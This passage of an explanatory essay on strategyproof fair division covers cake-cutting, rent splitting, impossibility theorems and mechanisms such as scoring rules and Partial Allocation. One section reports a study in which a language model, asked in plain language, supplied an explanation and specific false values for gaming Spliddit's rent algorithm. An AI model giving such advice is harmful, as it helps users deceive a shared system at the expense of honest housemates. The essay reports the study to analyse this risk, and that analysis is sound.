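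The experiment is better evidence about the people who might face A than about A itself. The typical participant learned slowly and left many points unclaimed, and so would pose little risk to an honest H. A program that remembers each choice and never makes a cut it has already ruled out would not have these weaknesses.

### Advice from a language model

People can also get help with lying. Housemates can use the website Spliddit to divide their rent. They report how much each room is worth to them, and an algorithm assigns rooms and rents so that, according to these reports, nobody would prefer another room at its rent. Spliddit's creators acknowledged that stronger protection against lying would be desirable, but assumed it would make little difference in practice because users don't know the details of the algorithm.

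Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) tested this assumption in *When AI Democratizes Exploitation* by asking the language model Claude Opus 4.1 how to game the algorithm. The model answered a single request in everyday language with an explanation and specific false values to report. They then tried four scenarios in Spliddit's online demonstration, each with five invented housemates sharing a rent of $36.

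In their main scenario, three housemates coordinate their reports and succeed in keeping the other two out of the three best rooms. In a further scenario, the other two respond with false reports of their own. If the values in the study's honest scenario are everyone's true values, we can calculate what each person gained or lost by subtracting their rent from the value of their room.

| | The three in the coalition | The other two |
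|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | $0.80 each | $0.80 each |
| Only the coalition lies | $0.80, −$0.20 and −$1.20 | $0.80 each |
| The other two also lie | $1.40, −$0.60 and $0.40 | $0.40 and −$0.60 |

By this measure, the coalition did not harm the two tenants outside it. They got rooms they valued less, but their rents fell by the same amount. They lost out only when they lied in response. Two members of the coalition paid more for their new rooms than the rooms were worth to them.

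An honest housemate never pays more than their room is worth to them, whatever the others report. This guarantee is much like the guarantee of half in two-party division. The five rooms are worth $36 in total to that person and cost $36 in total, so value minus rent averages zero over the rooms. An honest housemate doesn't envy any other room at its rent, so the value of their own room minus its rent must be at least that average.

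The study shows that users no longer need to understand an algorithm to get detailed instructions for manipulating it. It covered only a few constructed scenarios on one website, so it can't show how often such advice would work or how much one well-advised person could gain alone. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so it would be unwise to count on the advice staying this poor.

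### What still holds against an informed opponent

The guarantee to an honest party still holds because its proof covers every report the other side could make, including one based on complete knowledge. An honest H keeps at least 50 points in cut-and-choose, Adjusted Winner and leftmost leaves, no matter how well A predicts H's report or how fast A computes.

H has no such guarantee for any of the 30 points of surplus. Risk, obscurity and difficult calculations may stop A from taking all of them, but only while A is poorly informed, cautious or slow. Sealed, simultaneous reports still help, because A must then predict what it could otherwise learn from H's mark or a moving knife. The less accurate A's prediction, the less of the surplus it can expect to take.

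## Why strategyproof, fair and efficient division is mostly impossible

Knowing H's values does not help A choose a report under a strategyproof mechanism. H's report determines which shares A can get by varying its own report, and an honest report always gets A the share it values most among them.

The rule that halves every good gives each party a menu with only one option. To share the surplus, a mechanism must offer longer menus, with A's options depending on what H wants and H's on what A wants. Their choices must also be compatible, because A can only take what H leaves. In most settings, no system of menus does this for every pair of valuations while also giving both parties a fair share. The theorems below cover deterministic mechanisms without payments, and most hold even with only two parties.

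### Procedures that ask questions

Most classical cake-cutting procedures, including cut-and-choose, fit the Robertson-Webb model, in which parties answer two kinds of question. They either mark the point where the piece to the left reaches a certain value or state how much they value a piece between existing marks. The procedure then allocates the pieces between the marks.

*A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2015) proves that any deterministic, strategyproof procedure of this kind for two parties is a dictatorship, in which the same party gets the whole cake whatever the two want. The theorem assumes that both parties are "hungry", meaning they put some value on every part of the cake. With three or more hungry parties, at least one always gets nothing. For example, one party could cut, a second choose, and a third take the remaining piece. The cutter has no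 reason to lie, because it gets nothing whatever it says.

The theorem also assumes that every cut falls on a point that one of the parties marked. Brânzei (2015), in *Computational Fair Division*, points out that the theorem needs this assumption. A mediator that may cut at 0.5 without asking anyone can give the left half to H and the right half to A, which is strategyproof and not a dictatorship.

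To see why the parties' control over the cuts matters, consider that a strategyproof procedure can never give one side everything unless it is a dictatorship. Suppose H is not a dictator but gets everything at some pair of valuations. H must then get everything whenever A reports the same valuation, because otherwise H could gain by switching to the report that got it everything. But since H is not a dictator, some other report gets A a piece against at least one of H's possible valuations. When H has that valuation, A can gain by switching to that report, so the procedure is not strategyproof.

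So both sides get something, and at some point a mark separates a piece of H's from a piece of A's. Whoever made that mark could have moved it slightly to enlarge its own piece, then answered every later question as before. If the other side also answers as before, a procedure that relies only on the answers will hand out the pieces in the same order, and the party that moved the mark gains. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy in such a procedure, because a dominant strategy must be best against every way the other side might behave.

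Letting a procedure also take account of where on the cake the marks fall does not help. Brânzei shows that if a strategyproof procedure can give every party something, so can a strategyproof one that uses only the answers.

### Full reports on a cake

A mechanism can ask for complete valuations instead and make its own cuts. Giving H the left half of the cake and A the right half isn't proportional, since H might want only the right half. Bu and colleagues prove that no deterministic, strategyproof mechanism is proportional for every pair of valuations. This holds for two hungry parties even if the mechanism can hand out any number of separate slices and discard some of the cake.

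The proof assumes that such a mechanism exists and examines its allocations in six cases. The cake has four parts of equal length, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which need not be single intervals. The table gives each party's value density on the four parts, where 0 stands for a positive number close to zero.

| Case | H's density on *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | A's density on *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | H must get | A must get |
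|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | *a*, *b* | *c*, *d* |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | *a*, *b* | *c*, *d* |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | *a*, *c* | *b*, *d* |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | *a*, *c* | *b*, *d* |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | *a*, *b* | *c*, *d* |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | no division works | no division works |

(In cases 4 and 6, H values *c* slightly more than *b* or *d*. In cases 5 and 6, A values *a* slightly less than *c* or *d*.)

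In case 1, each party needs half the length, and we call H's share *a* and *b*. In case 2, A could get *c* and *d* by reporting as in case 1, and H still needs half the length, so the division stays the same.

In case 3, H can't get more than half the length, or it would give its case 3 report in case 2. Within that limit, both parties get half their value only if each gets half of *a* and *b* combined and half of *c* and *d* combined. The names *a* and *c* now refer to the parts that H gets.

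In case 4, H could report as in case 3 and get *a* and *c*, which H values more than any other share of half the length. In case 5, A could report as in case 2 and get *c* and *d*, which are the best half for A.

In case 6, H could get all of *a* by reporting as in case 5, so the mechanism has to give H nearly all of *a*. But A can't get much more than half of *c* and *d* together, or in case 4 it would report as in case 6. A values *a*, *c* and *d* about equally and ends up with the equivalent of one of them. That is about a third of the total value to A, less than the half that would be a proportional share.

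The conflict remains even if the guarantee is slightly lower. Bu and colleagues show that no such mechanism can guarantee both parties even 97.4% of a proportional share, or 48.7 points instead of 50. They leave open whether a lower guarantee, such as 40 points, is possible.

The answer is much worse for mechanisms that must give each party a single piece. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (Menon and Larson, 2017) shows that a strategyproof mechanism of this kind can't guarantee every party a positive share, however small, if it hands out every part of the cake that anyone wants. The paper also shows that if a mechanism gives two hungry parties one piece each and guarantees both of them g points, a lie can gain g points, or very nearly that, under some valuations. A proportional mechanism has g = 50, so a party that would get about 50 by being honest can sometimes get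 almost the whole cake by lying.

### A proof with three possible tastes

The conflict between strategyproofness, envy-freeness and efficiency has a short proof when each party gets a single interval. Bhattacharya and Khare show that the three are compatible only if the parties' possible preferences have at most two different balanced cuts. This holds even if values are not additive, as long as each party always prefers an interval to any smaller interval inside it.

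An envy-free and efficient cut lies between the two balanced cuts, and the party whose balanced cut is further left gets the left piece. If the balanced cuts coincide, the cut must fall there, and either party may get the left piece.

Let l, m and h be possible balanced cuts, in order from left to right. Let (l, h) be the case in which H's balanced cut is l and A's is h. Suppose some mechanism has all three properties.

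1. At (l, m), (l, h) and (m, h), H gets the left piece. H therefore wants the cut as far right as possible, and A wants it as far left as possible.
2. Only H's report differs between (l, h) and (m, h). If the cut were further right in one of these cases, H would gain by giving the report that leads to it. So the cut is the same in both.
3. Only A's report differs between (l, h) and (l, m), so by the same reasoning the cut is the same in those two cases.
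4. All three cases therefore have the same cut. At (l, m) it can't lie to the right of m, and at (m, h) it can't lie to the left of m, so it must be at m.
5. With the parties swapped, the same argument puts the cut at m in the cases (m, l), (h, l) and (h, m), where A gets the left piece.
6. At (l, l) the cut is at l, and one party gets the larger-looking interval from l to 1. Suppose A gets it. Then at (l, m), A honestly reports m and gets the interval from m to 1, but by reporting l it would get everything from l to 1. So A must get the left piece at (l, l).
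7. If H got the right piece at (l, l), H could gain in the same way at (m, l). So H must get the left piece too, which is impossible.

In the running example, H's balanced cut is at 1/3 and A's is at 2/3. Suppose the third possibility is a party that cares only about length, so its balanced cut is at 1/2. The mechanism would then have to cut at 1/2 when H faces A. Each would get 65, which looks ideal.

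If both parties report H's tastes, one of them has to get the interval from 1/3 to 1. If the second party gets it, a second party that cares only about length can report H's tastes and get 66.7 points instead of 50. If the first party gets it, a first party that cares only about length can gain in the same way.

If only l and h are possible, nothing forces the cut to m, and a version of cut-and-choose has all three properties. H reports its balanced cut, and the mechanism cuts there. H gets the left piece if it reports l and the right piece if it reports h. Either way, an honest H values the two pieces equally. If H's balanced cut is l and it claims h, it gets only the interval from h to 1, which it values less. A's report has no effect, and A always gets a piece it likes at least as much as H's.

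In the running example, H would get X, worth 50 to H, and A would get Y and Z, worth 80 to A. Bhattacharya and Khare prove that the only other rule with all three properties is the same rule with the parties' roles swapped, so that A's report decides. Strategyproofness therefore forces the mechanism to favour one party even here, and a small uncertainty about where H's balanced cut lies rules out both rules.

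Any two of the three properties are compatible. Giving H the whole cake is strategyproof and efficient. Giving nobody anything is strategyproof and envy-free. A third rule cuts the cake at H's balanced cut and gives the left piece to the party whose balanced cut is further left. This rule is envy-free and efficient, but H can gain by misreporting its balanced cut.

### Goods on a fixed list

When the list of goods is fixed, as it is with X, Y and Z, halving each good is strategyproof and envy-free. The conflict appears only when the mechanism must also be efficient, and the running example is enough to prove it.

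Suppose a mechanism always returns a division that is envy-free and efficient according to the reports. If A reports 49, 30.5 and 20.5 against an honest H, H gets little more than X, as before, and A gets at least 79 points. If the mechanism is strategyproof, A must also get at least 79 points by reporting honestly.

But H can do the same. If A is honest and H reports 20.5, 30.5 and 49, H gets X and nearly all of Y, worth at least 79 to H. So H must also get at least 79 by being honest. Together they would need 158 points, but no division of these goods gives them more than 130. Under honest reports, at least one of them gets 65 or less, so that party can gain at least 14 points by lying.

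This leaves mechanisms that are efficient without being fair. Leonid Hurwicz gave the first impossibility result of this kind in 1972. He showed that when two people each start with some of two goods and may trade, no strategyproof mechanism can always be efficient and leave both at least as well off as they would be without trading. If each starts with half of everything, the requirement that neither ends up worse off amounts to the guarantee of 50 points.

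Lin Zhou showed in 1991 that even without this condition, a strategyproof and efficient mechanism for two people must be a dictatorship. His theorem covered a broad class of preferences and left open whether the same was true of simpler ones. In 1996 James Schummer proved that it is true of linear preferences, the additive values used here. Menon and Larson note that his result carries over to cakes, so a strategyproof and efficient mechanism there can't protect both parties either.

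H and A can divide three listed goods with a strategyproof mechanism that guarantees each of them half, but they have to give up some of the surplus.

### Why a cake is harder than a list

A list of divisible goods is a special kind of cake in which everyone's value density changes only at the same known points. On other cakes those points depend on the reports, so Menon and Larson distinguish two kinds of lie a mechanism must prevent: lies about how much a stretch is worth and lies about where the density changes.

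Suppose the mediator marks every point where either reported density changes, then gives the left half of each stretch between marks to H and the right half to A. If both report honestly, each gets exactly 50, because neither party's density varies within a stretch.

Now suppose A values all parts of the cake equally, while H has its usual values for X, Y and Z, which lie in that order from left to right. If H is honest, it gets the left half of each good, worth 25 + 15 + 10 = 50. But if H also claims to value all parts equally, the mediator treats the cake as a single good and gives H the left half. That half contains X and half of Y, which are worth 65 to H, so the lie gains it 15 points. Giving H the right halves instead would stop this lie, but a party whose values rose from left to right could then gain in the same way.

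H and A could avoid the problem by agreeing on the boundaries before either reports anything. Whether that is fair depends on the goods. An hour of computing time on identical machines is worth about as much as any other hour, so splitting the hours evenly treats both sides equally. One half of a plot of land may be worth much more than the other, and H and A may disagree about which half is better. Dividing the plot into smaller and smaller lots brings each half closer to half the total value, but they have to choose those lots without using the reports.

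### Goods that cannot be split

Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues described every deterministic, strategyproof mechanism that allocates all the indivisible goods between two parties. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, explain that each mechanism divides the goods into groups and applies one of two rules to each group independently.

Under a picking rule, one party chooses from a fixed menu of bundles and the other gets the rest. In the running example, if H may choose any one good, H takes X, worth 50 to H, and A gets Y and Z, worth 80 to A. The rule is strategyproof because H gets its favourite bundle on the menu and A's report has no effect.

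Under an exchange rule, each party starts with a fixed bundle, and the two swap only if each prefers the other's bundle. Suppose H starts with Z and A with X, and A gets Y whether or not they swap. H and A both want to swap, so they again end with 50 and 80. Neither can gain by lying, because a false report can only cause a swap the liar doesn't want or prevent one it wants.

If A preferred X to Z, however, it would refuse to swap, leaving H with Z while A kept X and Y. H values Z at 20 but would value A's share at 30 even without X. The exchange rule therefore doesn't guarantee envy-freeness up to one good, the weaker standard that taking turns satisfies.

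Letting H pick one good out of three satisfies envy-freeness up to one good, but this approach fails on longer lists. If H may pick any 50 of 100 goods, H might take every good A wants. To protect A, H's options would have to depend on A's report, which would give A a reason to lie. Halpern and colleagues report that no deterministic, strategyproof mechanism can guarantee envy-freeness up to one good in general. Later work extends this result to any fixed number of goods, so allowing H to disregard five or ten goods in A's share would not help.

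Taking turns avoids this kind of unfairness because each party's later options depend on what the other has taken. But A can exploit that dependence, as it did in the earlier example with four goods. Requiring efficiency leads to dictatorship here too, with one party taking everything it wants and the other getting what is left.

### What the theorems leave open

A proof can rule out a mechanism by finding just a few pairs of valuations where it fails, and those pairs may be rare. Halpern and colleagues therefore study two parties dividing indivisible goods whose values are drawn independently at random from the same distribution. They find that no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than about 85.4% of the highest possible expected total value for every such distribution, and they construct one that achieves this.

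In the worst example, a good is worth almost nothing to a party about 41% of the time and roughly 1 point about 59% of the time. Very rarely, it is worth an enormous amount, which raises the average to about 1 point.

| Way of assigning the goods | Expected total value per good |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| Best strategyproof mechanism | at most 1.41 |
| Best assignment, with all values known | 1.66 |

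A strategyproof mechanism can capture at most about 63% of the possible improvement over random assignment. When one party picks, it may take a good it values at 1 without knowing that the other side values it highly. Even so, for any given distribution, some strategyproof mechanism reaches the 85.4% figure and almost always leaves neither party envious when there are very many goods. This is encouraging for H if the list is long and the two sides' tastes are independent. If H and A want the same few goods, the result doesn't apply.

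A mechanism that only needs to be Bayesian incentive compatible can preserve almost all of the total, but an A that knows H's actual valuation can still gain by lying.

Better mechanisms are also possible when the parties' preferences are restricted. Menon and Larson describe earlier work in which a mechanism can be strategyproof, envy-free and efficient because each party wants only some parts of a cake and cares only about how much of those parts it gets. Bu and colleagues have a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism for cases where everyone's value density rises in the same direction, as it might for advertising slots nearer the top of a page. They also show that requiring efficiency would again rule out any positive guarantee.

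Bhattacharya and Khare consider parties that can have too much of a good. If H's favourite piece at the left end and A's favourite piece at the right end don't overlap, the goods aren't really scarce. The mechanism can then give each exactly what they want and leave the middle unused, so neither has any reason to lie.

A mechanism can also use chance. If a fair coin decides who gets the whole cake, neither side can gain by lying and each gets 50 points on average, although one of them ends up with nothing. Brânzei and Miltersen construct randomized procedures in which participants answer questions, receive approximately fair shares, and do best on average by being honest. Bu and colleagues warn that people differ in how they feel about risk, that a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find, and that those who do badly in the draw may feel unfairly treated. If A ran the lottery, H would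 also need a way to check it.

Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic cake-cutting mechanism can be both strategyproof and proportional, even if it can throw some of the cake away. For a fixed list of goods, though, the threat of withholding part of a party's share can make some lies unprofitable while letting the parties keep some of the surplus.

Payments would change the problem more fundamentally, because a party that claimed more could compensate the other for its loss. H and A would then need a currency they both value, and a party short of money could lose goods it wants very much.

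## Mechanisms in which lying does not pay, and what they cost

For a fixed list of goods such as X, Y and Z, the simplest strategyproof mechanism halves everything, which gives H and A 50 points each. More complex mechanisms are designed to divide part of the surplus without giving either side a reason to lie.

### Rewarding honest reports with a scoring rule

One solution comes from forecasting, where an employer can encourage a meteorologist to be honest by basing pay on a proper scoring rule. This formula scores a forecast once the weather is known, and forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

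Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan show in *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* that dividing goods is mathematically the same problem as taking bets. To someone who thinks rain has a 50% chance, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 50 cents. If goods replace tickets, and values that add up to 1 replace probabilities, a betting scheme that rewards honest forecasts becomes a mechanism that rewards honest valuations.

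A common choice is the quadratic scoring rule. Write u_g for the value a party reports for good g, as a fraction of the total. The party's score for that good is

s_g(u) = ½ (1 + 2u_g − Σ u_k²),

where the sum runs over all the goods. The score always lies between 0 and 1. H's fraction of good g is ½ plus half the difference between H's score and A's, and A gets the rest. In the running example, the squares of each side's values add up to 0.38.

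| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's score | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| A's score | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| H's fraction | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| A's fraction | 35% | 50% | 65% |

H gets 32.5 + 15 + 7 = 54.5 points, and so does A.

To see why honesty is best, let v be H's true values, u its report and r A's report. By H's true values, its share is worth

½ + ½ Σ v_g s_g(u) − ½ Σ v_g s_g(r).

H's report affects only the middle term. Inserting the formula for the score and rearranging gives

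Σ v_g s_g(u) = ½ (1 + Σ v_g² − Σ (u_g − v_g)²).

The last sum is zero if H tells the truth and positive if it lies, so every lie leaves H worse off, whatever A reports. The loss is a quarter of Σ (u_g − v_g)².

By the same algebra, an honest H gets ½ + ¼ Σ (v_g − r_g)². This is never less than ½, and the mechanism hands everything out, so H never envies A. If both parties are honest, they gain equally, and they gain more the more their tastes differ. Here the squared differences add up to 0.18, and a quarter of that is the extra 4.5 points.

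In Adjusted Winner, A could raise its share from 65 to 79.5 by reporting 49, 30.5 and 20.5, a near-copy of H's values. Under the quadratic rule, the same report lowers A's share from 54.5 to 50.2. H loses only an eighth of a point if it mistakenly reports 45, 30 and 25 instead of its true values of 50, 30 and 20.

This protection leaves H and A with only 9 of the 30 points of surplus, so together they get 109 points when they could have had 130.

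### Letting each side choose from a menu

Put more simply, the scoring-rule mechanism splits the stock into two identical halves. H chooses a bundle from a fixed menu for one half, and A gets what is left of that half. A then chooses from the same menu for the other half, and H gets what is left. Under the quadratic rule, H's scores are the shares it chooses from the first half: 81% of X, 61% of Y and 51% of Z.

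Neither side can affect the other's menu, so each does best by choosing what it really wants. Guo and Conitzer (2010) call such mechanisms swap-dictatorial in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*. In their description, a coin toss determines which side chooses for the whole stock, which gives the same shares on average.

*An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms* (2024), an extended version of the work on wagering, proves that with two parties, and under mild technical conditions, every strategyproof mechanism that wastes nothing is based on scoring rules. Designing such a mechanism therefore means designing its menu.

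A very simple menu offers any one good. H takes all the X in its half, and A takes all the Z in the other half. H ends up with X and half of Y, A ends up with Z and half of Y, and each has 65 points. This mechanism is strategyproof and captures the entire surplus in the running example. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) uses a version for n parties, in which each party names its n − 1 favourite goods.

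This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the mechanism isn't efficient for every pair of valuations. Suppose H values X, Y and Z at 45, 40 and 15, and A values them at 45, 15 and 40. Both choose X, so each gets half of everything, worth 50. Each would have 62.5 if H could trade its half of Z for A's half of Y, but they can't express that through the menu.

Guo and Conitzer's own menu uses play money. The choosing side has a budget of 1, and the price of each good rises the more it buys of that good. Suppose the price per unit is 0.58 plus what the buyer has already spent on that good. H then spends 77% of its budget on X and the rest on Y, and gets 84% of X and 33% of Y from its half. A does the same with Z and Y. Each side ends up with 62.6 points. The last part of a good is expensive, so a buyer leaves it to the other side unless it wants that good very much.

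### Throwing some of the goods away

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) propose the Partial Allocation mechanism in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*. It starts from an efficient division and discards part of each side's share to remove the incentive to lie.

1. Find the division that maximises the product of the two reported values. Here it gives each side 65.
2. Work out how much H's presence costs A. Without H, A would get everything, worth 100. With H, A gets 65, which is 65% as much.
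3. Give H 65% of its share and discard the rest. Do the same for A.

Each side gets 0.65 × 65 = 42.25 points, for a total of 84.5. H gets 65% of X and 32.5% of Y, and A gets 65% of Z and 32.5% of Y. The remaining 35% of each good, worth 45.5 points in all, goes to nobody.

H can't gain by lying. Its final value is its true value for its original share, multiplied by A's reported value for A's share and divided by 100. The mechanism picks the division that maximises the product of the two reported values, so if H is honest, it picks the division that gives H the highest final value. If H lies, the mechanism maximises a different product, which can't give H a higher final value than honesty would.

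Each party gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value it would get in the product-maximising division, however many parties there are. When there are only two, each gets at least half. The guarantee also covers goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as computers and the power to run them, which the additive model leaves out. Cole and colleagues prove that no strategyproof mechanism that works for any number of parties can guarantee everyone more than half of their value in the product-maximising division.

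Their other mechanism, Strong Demand Matching, works best when many people compete for a few goods. They had in mind the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The guarantee depends on the prices that would clear the market if each bidder had a budget of 1. Each price is divided by the same price rounded up to a whole number, and the smallest result is the fraction of their value in the efficient division that everyone is sure to get. If every price is at least 100, that fraction is at least 100/101, or about 99%. In the running example, Y's price is 0.46, so the guarantee is only 46%.

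The table below compares the mechanisms with Adjusted Winner, which isn't strategyproof. The last two columns show what happens if A reports its near-copy of H's values while H reports honestly.

| Mechanism | H and A, both honest | Joint value | H, if A sends the near-copy | A, if A sends the near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Winner | 65 each | 130 | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Halving every good | 50 each | 100 | 50 | 50 |
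| Quadratic scoring rule | 54.5 each | 109 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| One-good menu | 65 each | 130 | 50 | 50 |
| Rising prices | 62.6 each | 125.3 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Partial Allocation | 42.25 each | 84.5 | 25.5 | 40.0 |

Against an informed A, H keeps about 50 points in Adjusted Winner or cut-and-choose. Replacing either procedure with the quadratic rule gives H about 4 more points but lowers the joint value by 21, because A's share drops from about 80 to 54.5. Partial Allocation would leave H with 42.25 points, less than the 50 or so it keeps when outwitted.

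Strategyproofness also doesn't stop A from hurting H if A is willing to give up some of its own points. Under Partial Allocation, A can make H lose almost 17 points by giving up about 2. Under the quadratic rule, A has to give up 4.3 points to make H lose 4.5. If A cares about having more than H as well as about what it gets, honesty may no longer be its best strategy.

Partial Allocation does much better when the parties want different things. The next table gives each side's value for four pairs of tastes. The last row has 100 goods. H values 50 of them at 2 points each, and A values the other 50 at 2 points each.

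| Tastes | Best equal division | Quadratic rule | One-good menu | Rising prices | Partial Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| H 45, 40, 15; A 45, 15, 40 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 50 | 57.0 | 39.1 |
| Running example | 65 | 54.5 | 65 | 62.6 | 42.3 |
| 100 goods, no overlap | 100 | 51 | 51 | 51.7 | 100 |

When the two sides want different goods, neither side's presence reduces what the other can get, so Partial Allocation discards nothing. The three menus capture almost none of the surplus, because each side can claim only a small part of the long list of goods it wants. A menu that let each side take any 50 goods would capture all of the surplus here. But if H cared almost entirely about one good, it could still take 49 others that A wanted much more.

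### How much joint value the worst case leaves

Researchers usually measure the value lost to strategyproofness by comparing a mechanism's joint value with the highest joint value any division could give, using the valuations that make this ratio lowest. Halving every good scores 50%, since two parties with completely different tastes could have had 200 points between them but get only 100.

With two goods, the losses are modest. Guo and Conitzer found a rising-price menu that always achieves at least 82.8% of the highest joint value. *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (Cheung, 2016) raised this to five sixths, or 83.3%. A computer calculation showed that no strategyproof mechanism that allocates all the goods can beat five sixths by more than a billionth.

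Suppose H values two goods equally and A wants only the second. The highest possible total value is 150, reached by giving H the first good and A the second. Cheung's mechanism gives H about 85% of the first good and 35% of the second, and A gets the rest. H's share is worth 59.7 to H and A's is worth 65.3 to A, for a total of 125, exactly five sixths of the highest possible.

Discarding goods can raise the worst-case total. Cheung constructed a two-good mechanism that withholds some of the goods and guarantees strictly more than five sixths (83.3%). The calculated upper bound for such mechanisms is 86.4%.

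Cheung reports that Han and colleagues proved in 2011 that, as the number of goods grows, no swap-dictatorial mechanism can guarantee much more than half of the highest joint value. The later work on wagering found that almost every strategyproof mechanism for two parties that wastes nothing is swap-dictatorial, so doing better with many goods seems to require discarding something.

*Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*, by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, does this by combining a version of Partial Allocation with a swap-dictatorial mechanism. The combination guarantees two thirds for any number of goods. Cheung raised the guarantee to 67.8% by averaging several versions of Partial Allocation.

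A simple mixture shows why combining them helps. It divides half of the stock by halving every good and the other half by Partial Allocation, and it is still strategyproof because neither part gives anyone a reason to lie. If tastes are identical, halving loses nothing and Partial Allocation loses half. If tastes don't overlap, the reverse is true. In both cases the mixture achieves 75% of the maximum total. But when H values two goods equally and A wants only one of them, each method gives a total of 100 out of a possible 150, so the mixture achieves only two thirds.

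### What payments would change

With money, a mechanism could charge each side for the harm it does to the other, without discarding any goods. The standard method is the VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Suppose each point in the running example is worth a dollar. H's presence reduces A's value from 100 to 65, so H pays $35, and A pays $35 for the same reason. Partial Allocation instead discards 35% of each side's share. Cole and colleagues point out that discarding a fraction of the goods works much like a payment, except that nobody receives it.

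The division is now fully efficient, with goods worth 65 to each side, but someone has to receive the $70. If a third party keeps it, H and A each end up with a net value of 30, less than they would get by halving everything. They can't split the money, because H could then gain by a false report that increased A's payment. Guo and Conitzer note that with three or more parties, some mechanisms return a large part of the payments without giving anyone a reason to lie.

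Payments also let wealth affect who gets the goods. If A were willing to pay ten times as much for each good, its values would be $200, $300 and $500. A would then get all three goods and pay $100, the value H loses. H would get nothing unless it received that payment, but receiving it would give H a reason to exaggerate its values.

Guo and Conitzer explain that, without money, doubling all of a party's values doesn't change its choices. A mechanism without money can therefore put everyone's values on the same scale, which prevents A from outbidding H.

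### Mechanisms for a cake

A mechanism for dividing a cake can be strategyproof, envy-free and efficient if each party wants only some parts of the cake and cares only about how much of them it gets. Such valuations are called piecewise-uniform. Yiling Chen, John Lai, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia found a deterministic mechanism with these properties for any number of parties with such valuations.

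Their mechanism has to throw away the parts that nobody says they want. Otherwise H could pretend not to want a stretch that A doesn't want, hope to get it anyway, and claim a larger share of the rest. Discarding may be harmless when the resource is computing time, but if it is land, two hostile neighbours could fight over the unassigned strip.

*Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) solves this problem for two parties. One starts at the left end of the cake and the other at the right, and they eat towards each other at the same speed, skipping whatever they don't want. If one runs out of cake it wants, the other carries on. When they meet, each also gets the stretches that the other skipped.

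A party that claims a stretch it doesn't want only wastes time. If it leaves out a stretch it wants and would have reached, it loses that stretch to the other party, and in the time saved it can eat at most the same amount elsewhere. An honest party also gets at least half of what it wants, because the other party can't eat faster.

But the mechanism treats the two ends of the cake differently. Suppose one party wants only the left half and the other wants the whole cake.

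| | Party that wants the left half | Party that wants everything |
|---|---|---|
| The party that wants the left half starts on the left | 100 | 50 |
| The party that wants the left half starts on the right | 50 | 75 |

Bei and colleagues prove that this kind of bias is unavoidable, because no deterministic mechanism that hands out the whole cake can be strategyproof and envy-free while treating the parties the same regardless of who they are. H and A could toss a coin to decide who takes which end, since honesty is the best strategy from either one. But the mechanism doesn't work for the running example, where both want every part of the cake and differ only in how much they value each part.

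Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz proposed a randomized mechanism in 2010 that works for more general tastes. With two parties, it uses their reports to find two pieces of equal value to each party, then assigns the pieces at random. An honest H gets exactly 50 points whichever piece it receives. A gets each piece half the time, so it averages 50 points whatever it reports. Mechanisms like this, in which lying can't raise a party's average, are called truthful in expectation.

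If A copies H's report, one piece might be X and the other Y and Z. A then gets 20 or 80 with equal probability, so the lie exposes A to risk without raising its average. An honest H values both pieces equally, so it gets none of the surplus and does no better than if the goods were halved. However, the mechanism works on a cake, where halving does not.

A must not be able to predict or control the coin. Otherwise it could copy H's values and make sure of getting Y and Z, for the same 80 points as an informed cut. H would still get 50. An honest party has no reason to feel the unfairness that Bu and colleagues warn about, because it values both pieces equally.

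To protect the draw, H and A can each seal a 0 or a 1 in an envelope and open both together. The pieces go one way if the numbers match and the other way if they don't. As long as A can't read or predict H's number, A can't influence the odds. H should choose the number by tossing a coin, because A might be good at guessing what a person would pick.

### Lotteries for goods that cannot be split

Lotteries help even more with indivisible goods. Researchers often measure fairness here by a party's maximin share, which for H is the most it could guarantee itself by sorting the goods into two bundles and receiving the one it values less. Ma and colleagues report that no deterministic, strategyproof mechanism for dividing m goods between two parties can guarantee both more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their maximin shares. With 20 goods, that is only a tenth.

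In the running example, H's maximin share is 50, because X is worth as much to H as Y and Z together. The one-good menu works here as a lottery in which H gets X, A gets Z, and a coin toss decides who gets Y. Each side gets either 50 or 80 points, averages 65, and never envies the other.

Other lists of goods need more care, since a lottery that treats everyone well on average can still leave someone with almost nothing. Ma and colleagues report that in 2026 Moshe Babaioff, Uriel Feige and Noam Manaker Morag found a mechanism for two parties that is truthful in expectation and gives each party at least two thirds of its maximin share in every outcome. Ma and colleagues' own mechanism works for any number of parties and guarantees each at least a sixth of its maximin share.

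These are worst-case guarantees, and typical cases may be easier. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) cites an analysis of problems that people submitted to Spliddit. More than 70% had an envy-free solution, as did 93% of those with at least three times as many goods as people.

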